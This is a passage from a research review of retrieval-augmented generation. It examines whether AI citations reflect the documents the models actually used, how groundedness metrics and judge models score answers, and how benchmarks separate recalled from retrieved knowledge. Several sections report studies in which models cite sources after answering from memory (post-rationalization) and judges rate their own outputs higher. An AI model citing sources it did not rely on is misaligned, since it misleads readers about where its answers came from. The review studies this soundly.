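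Every model also needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues spent about 10 hours on one graphics processor and a few dollars on GPT-4o mini for each open model. A finished probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Closed commercial products do not expose those states, so only their developers could use such a probe.

Outsiders could run a closed product's answers through an open model instead. Yeh and colleagues report that their detector still works when one model examines another's text. But in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a 13B model's parametric score seemed less informative for text from other models. The open model's hidden states also show only how that model processes the text, not how the product arrived at its answer. Users can also ask a closed product where its answer came from, but Afendulev and colleagues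 did not establish how often such reports are accurate.

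## Is a citation honest if the model already knew the answer?

Users seldom need to ask where an answer came from, because many products attach citations to their statements. A reader can take a citation to mean that the cited passage confirms the statement, or that the model got the statement from that passage. The first meaning requires only *citation correctness*: the passage supports the statement. The second requires *citation faithfulness*. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

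1. The cited document is one that the search retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally affected the statement.

A citation is unfaithful if the passage supports the statement but had no part in producing it. By this definition, a model that already knows the answer can still cite faithfully if it takes the answer from the passage anyway, as Qwen2.5-7B usually seemed to do in *Cited but Unused*.

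The definition sets no minimum size for that part. In the invented factory example, the key passage made the model more likely to give the right year, but the model would usually have given that year anyway.

Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, use "citation faithfulness" for the share of an answer's claims that the cited documents support, which this report calls citation correctness. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific papers for each of 47 questions. The models mostly cited relevant papers (90.4% and 100% of their citations, respectively), but a judging model found that the cited papers supported only 41.7% and 52.8% of the claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mainly from memory. They may be right, but misreading the papers or mistakes by the single judging model would also lower the score.

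### One citation, two histories

Wallat and colleagues extend their Berlin example to two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the second says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" could arrive at its citation in three ways:

- It reads the answer in the first document and cites that document. The citation is faithful.
- It recalls the answer, looks for a document that agrees and cites the first. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
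- It recalls the answer and cites the second document because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is incorrect.

The last two are cases of *post-rationalization*, in which a model answers first and then cites a passage that seems to fit. A reader can catch the nightlife citation by opening the document, but the other two cases produce the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

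The difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital, but it matters more when the documents change. If a model recalls a drug dose from memory and cites a guideline that happens to agree, it may still give the same dose and citation after the guideline has changed. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may struggle to check whether they support a statement.

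*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives an example of correct citations that may not reflect what influenced the answer. A small model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Deleting one of the cited documents affected the output only weakly, and less than deleting any one of seven uncited documents. This is weak evidence, because the test measures changes in wording and sets its threshold so that about half the documents count as influential.

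### Citations added afterwards

Some systems write an answer first and then search for passages that support it. Others show the model documents before it answers but still add the citations in a separate search. Wallat and colleagues call both approaches unfaithful by design, because the step that chooses the citation has no information about how the model produced the statement. If the model has seen the documents, the later search may find the passage the model used, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

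Such citations can still score well. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers and then matched the sentences to passages by similarity. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this method scored 93.7 out of 100 for finding the right document and 75.1 for finding the right passage. Both scores were higher than those of any method they tested in which the model cited sources as it wrote. ASQA averages only 1.6 documents per question, which makes the right one easy to find. On biomedical questions with five documents each, the scores fell to 47.4 and 16.8. Even a perfect score would show only that the citations were correct.

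A model that writes its citations along with the answer has at least a chance of citing the document it used, so Wallat and colleagues chose such a model for their experiment.

### Planting words in the wrong document

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia.

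1. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The team selected a cited statement from the answer. These were usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They appended those words to a different document.
4. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its context.
5. The team checked whether it now cited the altered document for the statement.

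A document that merely ends with "Emperor penguin" doesn't show which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites it is probably matching words. The model cited altered documents in 12% of cases when they were random, 57% when it had earlier judged them relevant but not cited them, and 55% when it had earlier cited them for something else.

The original statement reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers, and the rates seem to count only those answers (116 of 936 for random documents). Counting every new answer would lower the 57% to roughly 36–40%, if the model never cited the altered document for a statement that had disappeared.

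In an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, up to 57% of citations went to documents that the researchers had altered to attract them. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, but ordinary documents do not contain planted copies of the model's own words. The experiment therefore measures how easily planted text can mislead the model, not how many of its everyday citations are unfaithful.

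### What the missing control changes

The model might have cited some of these documents without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control that leaves the words out and calculated the difference:

attributable rate = P(model cites the document | words planted) − P(model cites the document | no words planted)

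Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5 7B and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each sentence in the model's answer, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its prompt.

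The table gives the rate with planted words minus the control rate, in percent.

| Document that received the words | Natural Questions | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited | 14.0 − 0 = 14.0 | 2.9 − 0 = 2.9 |
| From another question | 10.8 − 0 = 10.8 | 2.2 − 0.1 = 2.1 |
| Cited elsewhere, counting a citation anywhere in the answer | 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 | 89.6 − 100 = −10.4 |
| Cited elsewhere, counting only the matching sentence | 13.0 − 0 = 13.0 | 10.8 − 0.2 = 10.6 |

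For retrieved but uncited documents, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt. The model always chose the most probable next token, so it would write its original answer again, and that answer did not cite the document for the statement.

The researchers selected documents that the original answer already cited elsewhere, so the control rate is 100% if one counts a citation anywhere in the answer. By that count, planting words in the documents made the model cite them less often, and the 84.1% rate does not prove widespread post-rationalization. The effect is positive only if one counts just the citations for the matching sentence.

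This artefact may not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents, because they say they looked for citations of the planted statement itself. But without a control, we can't tell how much of the 55% the planted words caused.

The control also does not explain why Command R+ cited retrieved but uncited documents in 57% of cases and Qwen in only 14.0%. Citation format may be part of the reason, because Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement and so could add the altered document to its original source, while Qwen had to replace the original source with the altered document. The models and the planted words also differed, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the planted words did not reappear.

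The rate also depends heavily on the questions. With retrieved but uncited documents, it was 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, two other datasets based on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses general web text and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference explains its lower rate.

### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards final answers matching the reference. To see whether this also improves citations, Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents with Qwen2.5 7B, the base model for all three. They turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same passages. The table shows the attributable rates for retrieved but uncited documents.

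| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Of the twelve differences from the base model, only R-Search's 3.0-point drop on RAGTruth was statistically significant. This is unsurprising, since an agent earned the same reward for a correct answer whichever document it cited.

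The samples gave the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, 7 points is half the base model's rate, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter in that rate. On RAGTruth, the base rate was 2.9%, so a 7-point improvement was impossible, but the larger sample made smaller differences detectable. The results are therefore evidence against a large improvement on most of the datasets, but they do not rule out a modest one.

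The agents may also behave differently in normal use, where they search over several turns and write in their own format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. If it declined the questions that are hardest to cite correctly, its rate looks better than it should. Khan and Bhuyan had no version of Qwen trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't attribute the differences to reinforcement learning itself.

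### Does a moved citation mean the answer came from memory?

When the model moved its citation to the cartoon, Khan and Bhuyan concluded that it had cited a source it did not use. The experiment does not show this, because at least three explanations fit the same output.

| Source of the second answer | Why the model cited the cartoon | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The Ledger article | Its summary contained matching words | The model read the answer but cited the wrong document |
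| Memory | Its summary contained matching words | Post-rationalization |
| The planted words | The model had used them | Genuine reliance on a passage that offers only apparent support |

The experiment shows that wording can change which source the model cites. In the first and third cases, the model still took its answer from the documents.

The planted words make the third case hard to dismiss. "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished sentence, but it ends a text about Batman and the Joker, and the model had instructions to use only the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as following those instructions. They suggest checking a sample of the moved citations by hand. This could show how often the altered passage seems to support the claim, but not where the model got its answer.

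An unfaithful citation can also stay in place. The model could recall that Ledger played the Joker, find the article that confirms it and ignore the planted words. The test would not count this citation as unfaithful, even though it would be post-rationalized. The attributable rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often a model cites documents for answers from memory.

A more informative experiment would vary memory, wording and support separately:

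- **Memory:** Repeat the test with documents about an invented film. If citations move as often as they do for *The Dark Knight*, matching words are enough to explain the effect. If they move less often, memory probably contributes.
- **Wording and support:** Add "Heath Ledger plays the guitar" to one version of the cartoon summary, and to another a true statement about the Joker's actor that avoids the model's wording. A model that cites the first version more often is following words over meaning.
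- **Source of the answer:** Put one false name in the Ledger article and a different one in the planted sentence. The name in the answer then indicates whether the model used the article, the planted sentence or its memory, though only for cases where these sources conflict.

Another approach is to examine which internal states lead a model to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a simple question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal states from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer was not among those with the largest effect.

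This suggests that the model cites a document partly because the document names the same thing as the question, in a process that runs alongside answering. In further tests, amplifying the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the model would also cite a passage that names Uganda without giving its capital. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. They propose mapping that process too and comparing it with the citation process. If the components that carry the answer from the document to the output also drive the citation, that would be direct evidence of faithfulness.

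### Tying citations to their sources

The simplest remedy is to remove bad citations after the model has written its answer. Michaels and Johnson did this, and also filtered out weak passages before the model answered. The share of claims that the cited documents supported rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, which was not statistically significant. Deleting unsupported citations would also leave the correct but unfaithful ones in place.

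A system can also require a word-for-word quotation after every claim. With instructions alone, Qwen3 8B scored 12.8 out of 100 on ASQA for quoting the right passage. Yeginbergen and colleagues raised this to 55.1 by restricting the model to text from the documents when it writes a quotation, and to 61.9 by replacing inexact quotations with the closest match in the cited document. On biomedical questions, the replacement method raised Qwen's score from 6.2 to 24.2 but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 28.8 to 20.9.

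Quotations make an answer easier to check, but in this system the model writes the claim before it chooses the quotation. If it quoted first, the quotation could influence the claim, although a model that already knows the answer could still pick a quotation to fit that answer. Cohere's prompt has Command R+ predict which documents to cite before it writes anything, but the model still cited documents that had been altered with planted words.

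Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletion tests to choose better citations. For a statement R, a context C and cited sentences E, they calculate:

reward = log p(R | E alone) − log p(R | C without E)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. The model proposes up to ten citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. With a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to cite, this selection raised the citation score on a benchmark of long documents from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model on the selected citations raised the score to 77.9, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o graded the citations by whether they supported the statements, so these gains are in correctness. The benchmark did not measure reliance, which the reward is based on.

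The reward is also higher with a citation when memory would have been enough. In the factory example, the model gives "1962" with a probability of 0.72 when only the key passage is missing. If the probability is 0.95 with that passage alone, citing it gives a reward of ln 0.95 − ln 0.72 ≈ 0.28. Citing nothing gives ln 0.70 − ln 0.95 ≈ −0.31, where 0.70 is the closed-book probability and 0.95 is the probability with the full context. A system that maximises this reward will therefore cite the passage, even though the model would probably have given the same answer without it. The citation helps a reader check the year, but it does not show what part memory played in the answer.

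Choosing better citations leaves the answer unchanged. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, instead train an agent to rely more on what it retrieves. After each search, they compare the probability of the agent's next step a, which has m tokens, with and without access to the retrieved text:

reward = (1/m) × [log p(a | text visible) − log p(a | text hidden)]

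The method combines this reward with one for a correct final answer. Using the first reward alone made Qwen2.5 7B more responsive to irrelevant text as well. Its use of irrelevant evidence was 28.9%, compared with 11.3% when only correct answers earned a reward. With both rewards, its use of irrelevant evidence fell to 9.1%, and its use of helpful evidence rose to 60.7%.

The share of runs that Guo and colleagues classed as driven by evidence was 41.9%, compared with 29.9% for an agent whose training rewarded progress towards the correct answer. Among runs with correct answers, the share was 70.2%, compared with 59.4%. About 30% of the correct runs therefore still did not count as evidence-driven, and the classification depends partly on a language model. The experiment did not measure citations, so an agent that reads more carefully might still cite the wrong document.

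*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question into single hops and gives the agent credit for identifying each hidden entity, citing a document that supports it and linking the hops to the final answer. Agents trained this way consistently outperformed those rewarded only for correct answers and took fewer shortcuts. But an agent could still earn this credit by recalling an entity and then finding a document that confirms it.

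Khan and Bhuyan propose, but have not tested, penalising a model during training whenever planted words lead it to cite a document. This could teach the model to ignore misleading wording, but it would not penalise the Berlin case, in which the model recalls the answer and cites a document that supports it.

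## How do groundedness metrics score a correct answer that the documents do not support?

A typical groundedness metric measures only how much of an answer the retrieved passages support. In the *Romeo and Juliet* example, it gives the correct answer, "William Shakespeare", a score of zero because the retrieved biography does not mention the play. A wrong answer, such as "Christopher Marlowe", would also score zero.

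Many such metrics follow the same procedure:

1. Split the answer into claims, each stating one fact.
2. Check whether the retrieved passages support each claim.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

### From human raters to automatic scores

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test for the second step in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their test, a source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s". They call a supported sentence *attributable to identified sources* (AIS).

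The sentence has to make sense on its own before raters can apply the test. If a chatbot says "He was 25 years old", the rater first uses the conversation to work out that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that claim, although the reader has to do the subtraction. Five trained raters judged each output, and one unsupported detail was enough to fail it. They did not judge whether the output was true, because Rashkin and colleagues left the reliability of the source to other measures.

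Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, replaced the raters with a language model and the pass or fail with a share:

F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of claims in the answer and |V| is the number that the model judged supported. F, called *faithfulness*, measures how much of the answer the documents support, not whether the answer came from them. It needs no reference answer, so developers can use it on live questions.

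To check the metric, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT answer one question per page, once with the page and once without it. The metric agreed with human raters about which answer was more faithful in 95% of cases. However, the events happened after the model's training data ended, so the answers written without the page can't have contained many facts the model recalled from training. The 95% agreement is therefore little evidence of how well the metric handles true claims from memory.

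Developers still use this metric. *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, includes a version of it. Michaels and Johnson applied it in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The ten papers supplied with each question supported only 55.9% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and 55.3% of those in Claude Opus 4.7's. Yet these two models' answers resembled the hidden reference answers more closely than the other three systems' answers did. Many of the unsupported claims may therefore have been true, but the metric does not show how many.

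### Ten claims, scored four ways

Suppose an answer contains ten claims.

| Claims | Do the passages support them? | Are they true? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | No |

Eight of the answer's ten claims are true, so its accuracy is 80%. The documents support seven of the ten, so its groundedness is 70%. A second answer with the same seven supported claims and three false, unsupported ones would also score 70% for groundedness, but its accuracy would be 60%, because one of the supported claims is false.

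Deleting the two true but unsupported claims would raise the first answer's groundedness to 7/8, or 87.5%, and lower its accuracy to 6/8, or 75%. A developer who tunes a system only for groundedness would count the deletion as an improvement.

Scores also depend on how much the model writes. In the *Claudine's Return* example, the answer "Kelly Bundy" is a single unsupported claim, so it scores zero. "Christina Applegate appeared in *Claudine's Return*, and she played Kelly Bundy" scores 50% because one of its two claims is supported, even though the model took the role from memory both times.

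*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also compares each claim with a reference answer, so it can separate correct unsupported claims from incorrect ones, a distinction that a single score loses. *Self-knowledge* is the share of all claims that are correct but unsupported, here 20%. *Hallucination* is the share that are incorrect and unsupported, here 10%. The false claim that the passages support falls under *noise sensitivity*, also 10%. For the second answer, self-knowledge would be 0% and hallucination 30%.

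Researchers still use RAGChecker, for example in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025). The original results for GPT-4, averaged over ten datasets with two search methods, are as follows.

| Claims in GPT-4's answers | Keyword search (BM25) | Search by meaning (E5-Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and correct | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| Supported but incorrect | 30.3% | 32.4% |
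| Self-knowledge | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 5.7% |

The documents were probably not wrong about nearly a third of the claims. A claim counts as correct only if the reference answer contains it, so a true detail that the reference omits counts as incorrect. If the documents don't support that detail either, it counts as hallucination instead of self-knowledge. In the ten-claim example, if the reference omitted one of the two true but unsupported claims, self-knowledge would fall to 10% and hallucination would rise to 20%. The 3.4% and 1.4% are therefore probably too low.

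Self-knowledge and hallucination scores fall with better search, which Ru and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to use the information they receive. That may be right, but the scores would fall even if GPT-4's answers had stayed exactly the same, because better passages would support more of what it already remembered.

### One unsupported claim fails the response

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, is stricter and passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The ten-claim answer would fail, even if its only unsupported claim were a true fact from memory. The benchmark labels passing responses "accurate", although a response that repeats a document's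 mistake can pass.

A model could avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, the model could answer only that the company "faced challenges" in the third quarter. The judging models therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and they fail any response that does not.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the judges and published new results in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on grounding with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Gemini 3 Pro may have added more from memory, since it was much better at answering factual questions without documents (76.4% against 63.2%). But a model's factual recall evidently does not determine how closely it keeps to a document, because o3 and GPT-5 were about equally good at recall (57.1% and 55.8%) and scored 36.2%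 and 69.6% on grounding.

### Correct and grounded as separate questions

A study of legal research tools separates truth from support in its grading. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and reviewed the answers by hand. Under their rules, a true answer can receive three different grades:

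- It is accurate if it cites a source that supports it.
- It is incomplete if it lacks a proper citation. Refusals receive the same grade.
- It is a hallucination if it falsely asserts that a source supports it.

False answers also count as hallucinations. A lawyer who relies on a true statement of law with a false citation can still get into trouble in court, which is a good reason to grade such answers harshly. But the tools' overall hallucination rates, which ranged from 17% to 33% of the questions, combine these answers with false statements of law. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, which could mean that it often refused or often answered without support. These figures describe products from 2024.

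### How often do the judges make mistakes?

Both versions of FACTS Grounding compare the judging models with human labels. The table shows each judge's error rate with the instructions the researchers chose for it.

| Judge | Version | Passed an ungrounded response | Failed a grounded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 45.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | January 2025 | 56.5% | 5.2% |
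| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 32.3% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | 51.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 32.4% | 27.4% |

The two versions used different test responses, so the table does not show whether judges improved. The newer rates for ungrounded responses also come from only 68 cases, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. Even so, judges clearly miss many unsupported claims. If the newer error rates held for the whole benchmark, a model would score about 78% with all its responses grounded and about 42% with none grounded. The 36.2% for o3 is below both, so either the error rates vary between models or many of its responses failed for not addressing the request.

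These errors could occur because a judge misses a detail in a long document or fills a gap from its own memory, as an autorater can when it labels contexts. Two of the January 2025 judges had an instruction meant to prevent the second problem: "You should not employ world knowledge unless it is truly trivial." In their original prompt, Es and colleagues ask only whether the information in the context supports each statement.

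Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judging models can set their own knowledge aside. Each model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The team then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows its instructions should now accept a candidate that repeats the wrong answer and reject one that gives the true answer.

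On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the replacement reference matched a judge's own answer, its accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore do the task, but they were less accurate when the reference contradicted their own answer.

This is indirect evidence about groundedness, because the judges compared answers with a short reference instead of checking passages. Many of the replacements were also absurd. With plausible ones, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 77.1%. Accuracy fell most when judges had to accept a candidate that matched the false reference. The equivalent error in a groundedness test would be rejecting a claim that a mistaken document supports. A judge that fills a gap from memory makes the opposite error, because it accepts a claim that the document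 doesn't contain.

*Task Matters* also describes GPT-4o favouring its own knowledge when grading, and warns that the problem may be worse in stronger models. That warning is based on how GPT-5.2 answered questions when documents contradicted its memory, not on how it graded answers. GPT-5's small loss of accuracy in the experiment by Lee and colleagues is evidence against the warning.

A judge model is most likely to miss that the documents do not support an answer when it has memorized the same facts as the model that wrote it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that models from the same family share training data and blind spots, which can inflate scores. In the January 2025 version of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Using judges from several companies reduces this bias but does not help with famous facts that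 all of them know.

### What counts as common knowledge?

Judgements of support, like judgements of sufficient context, depend on how much background knowledge the rater allows. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201), and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

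A strict rater would call this bridging from memory, while a lenient one would consider it too obvious to need a source. In the ten-claim example, a lenient rater who accepted one of the two true but unsupported claims as common knowledge would raise groundedness from 70% to 80%. A ten-point difference between two systems may therefore reflect only how their judges treat such claims. An instruction to allow "truly trivial" knowledge would not make ratings consistent, because people differ on what is trivial, and a model that has stored most of Wikipedia may classify many claims that way.

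### Full marks for a recalled answer

Even a perfect judge would give full marks to both versions of the Berlin example, so a groundedness score does not show how much of an answer came from the documents.

RAGChecker's self-knowledge category has the same limitation. It counts only correct claims that are missing from the passages, so it omits recalled claims that the passages also state. It may also count lucky guesses, although Ru and colleagues write that correct claims missing from the passages can come only from the model's own knowledge. A self-knowledge score of 1.4% therefore does not mean that memory produced only 1.4% of the claims.

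### Canary questions

A tester can avoid judging support by asking questions whose answers are known to be missing from the document collection. Any answer to such a *canary question* is unsupported, so the tester only needs to check whether the system answers or declines.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used this method in August 2026 to compare three commercial products. They took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web page for each and gave all three products the same 1,000 pages. When they checked the pages, they found that 18 did not state the expected answer. They kept the 18 matching questions as canaries and ran the whole test three times, so each product had 54 chances to answer a canary.

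| Product | Model | Canaries answered | True answers among these | Correct on all questions | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 of 9 | 86.6% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 of 12 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 of 53 | 96.8% | 0.2% |

When the products answered, they were about equally accurate across all the questions (97.0% to 98.0%). They differed much more in what they did when the collection lacked the answer. Google's product almost always answered, and its 33 true canary answers counted as correct, which helped make it the most accurate of the three.

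Do Rosario and colleagues also calculated a second score with a penalty for wrong answers:

score = share correct − 4 × share wrong

Declining to answer neither earns nor loses points. For this score, the evaluators counted every answer to a canary (a question the documents do not answer) as wrong, even if it was true, because they consider a true but unsupported answer a sign that the system will invent answers when its memory fails. OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767.

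Counting true canary answers as wrong made little difference to this ranking. If they had counted as correct, the scores would have been about 0.872, 0.848 and 0.777, in the same order. The rule mattered more when the team raised the penalty from 4 to 9. CustomGPT.ai then beat Google by 0.645 to 0.588, but Google would have won by about 0.698 to 0.665 if true but unsupported answers had counted as correct.

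All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canaries. They disclose this, and they released their logs so that others can recalculate the results. They also gave OpenAI's and Google's products a message telling them to rely on the documents and explaining how to decline, but CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept such a message. This should have favoured the two competitors, which makes Google's 53 answers more striking.

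The sample is small, and the researchers found the canaries by accident instead of designing them. Repeating a question three times also adds less information than asking three different questions. CustomGPT.ai's apparent lead over OpenAI is a difference of three canaries against four, which is no evidence of a real difference. The gap between these two and Google's product is far too large to be due to chance, but it applies only to these models and settings, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

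The researchers attribute the canary answers to the models' memory, which is plausible for most of the true ones. But the collection included a page gathered for each canary, and Google's product reported using retrieved passages for almost every question. Some answers may therefore have combined a passage with memory, and some of the 20 false ones may have come from misreading a page that was on topic but lacked the answer.

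## How can a test separate what a model knew from what it read?

A retrieval system can score well on questions about public facts even if its search contributes nothing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave GPT-5 a sample of 74 HotpotQA questions. It answered 50.0% correctly without documents and 83.8% with the right documents. Four retrieval methods scored between 83.8% and 86.5%, a difference of two questions, which is far too small to rank them.

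A model can answer a test question from memory instead of from the text it was given. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) call this *knowledge leakage* in *SYNTHWORLDS*. They expect it to worsen through *benchmark ageing*, as developers train models on more text, which can include the benchmarks and the web pages behind them. They give the example of MuSiQue, whose makers wanted questions that no model could answer without the text. Llama 3.3 70B has since scored over 26% in F1 on it without any documents.

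### Two conditions for a valid test

Liu and colleagues propose two measures for a set of questions Q:

leakage error = Acc_no_ctx(Q)

answerability accuracy = Acc_gold(Q) − Acc_no_ctx(Q)

Leakage error is Acc_no_ctx, the share of questions a model answers correctly without documents. Answerability accuracy is Acc_gold, the share it answers correctly with exactly the documents that contain the evidence, minus Acc_no_ctx. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, leakage error is 0.500 and answerability accuracy is 0.838 − 0.500 = 0.338. A valid benchmark has low leakage error and high answerability accuracy, though the paper sets no threshold for either. High answerability accuracy is necessary because a set of impossible questions would also have no leakage.

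To meet both conditions, the team built *SeedRG*, which turns existing questions into new ones:

1. A model extracts the chain of facts that leads from the question to the answer.
2. It replaces each entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type in the question, the answer and the documents. A question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony.
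3. The system checks that the chain has kept its shape, so that the new question requires the same steps.
4. A model answers the new question three times without documents. If any answer is right, the system discards the question and tries other names.

Prompting a model to write new questions about unfamiliar things worked less well. One question was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which any current model can give from memory.

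The table compares the original HotpotQA questions with the renamed ones.

| Model | Correct without documents | Correct with the right documents | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% → 1.4% | 83.8% → 43.2% | 33.8 → 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% → 13.5% | 93.2% → 73.0% | 47.3 → 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% → 4.1% | 81.1% → 51.4% | 50.0 → 47.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that renaming cut leakage by at least 78%. This is true of the three models' average on each dataset, but Claude's leakage fell by only 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gain usually grew after renaming. It grew most on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where GPT-5's gain rose from 18 to 71 points.

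Renaming also widened the gap between the best and worst of the four retrieval methods on HotpotQA, from 2.7 to 17.6 points with GPT-5. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gap shrank for all three models (from 18.6 to 10.0 points with GPT-5). These comparisons are rough because each dataset had only 70 to 100 questions.

A bigger concern is in the middle column of the table, where GPT-5 had the right documents but answered only about half as many renamed questions correctly as original ones. Memory may have been helping it even with the documents, or the renaming may have damaged the questions. The two measures cannot show which, because the gain rose anyway.

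### Renaming a whole world

*SynthWorlds*, a method from Gu and colleagues, provides a cleaner comparison. The team took about 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and produced two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Dates in the invented world shift by 39 years. A model wrote the invented version first, so that it could not add remembered facts, and the team then converted the text to real names.

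Unlike an edited fact, a consistently renamed world does not contradict the model's memory. It also preserves general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals employ doctors. The difference in score between matching questions is the *knowledge advantage*:

KA = P_R − P_S

Here P_R is performance with real names and P_S is performance with invented ones. The table gives GPT-5 mini's F1 scores on 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions.

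| What the model received | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One round of retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Retrieval alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
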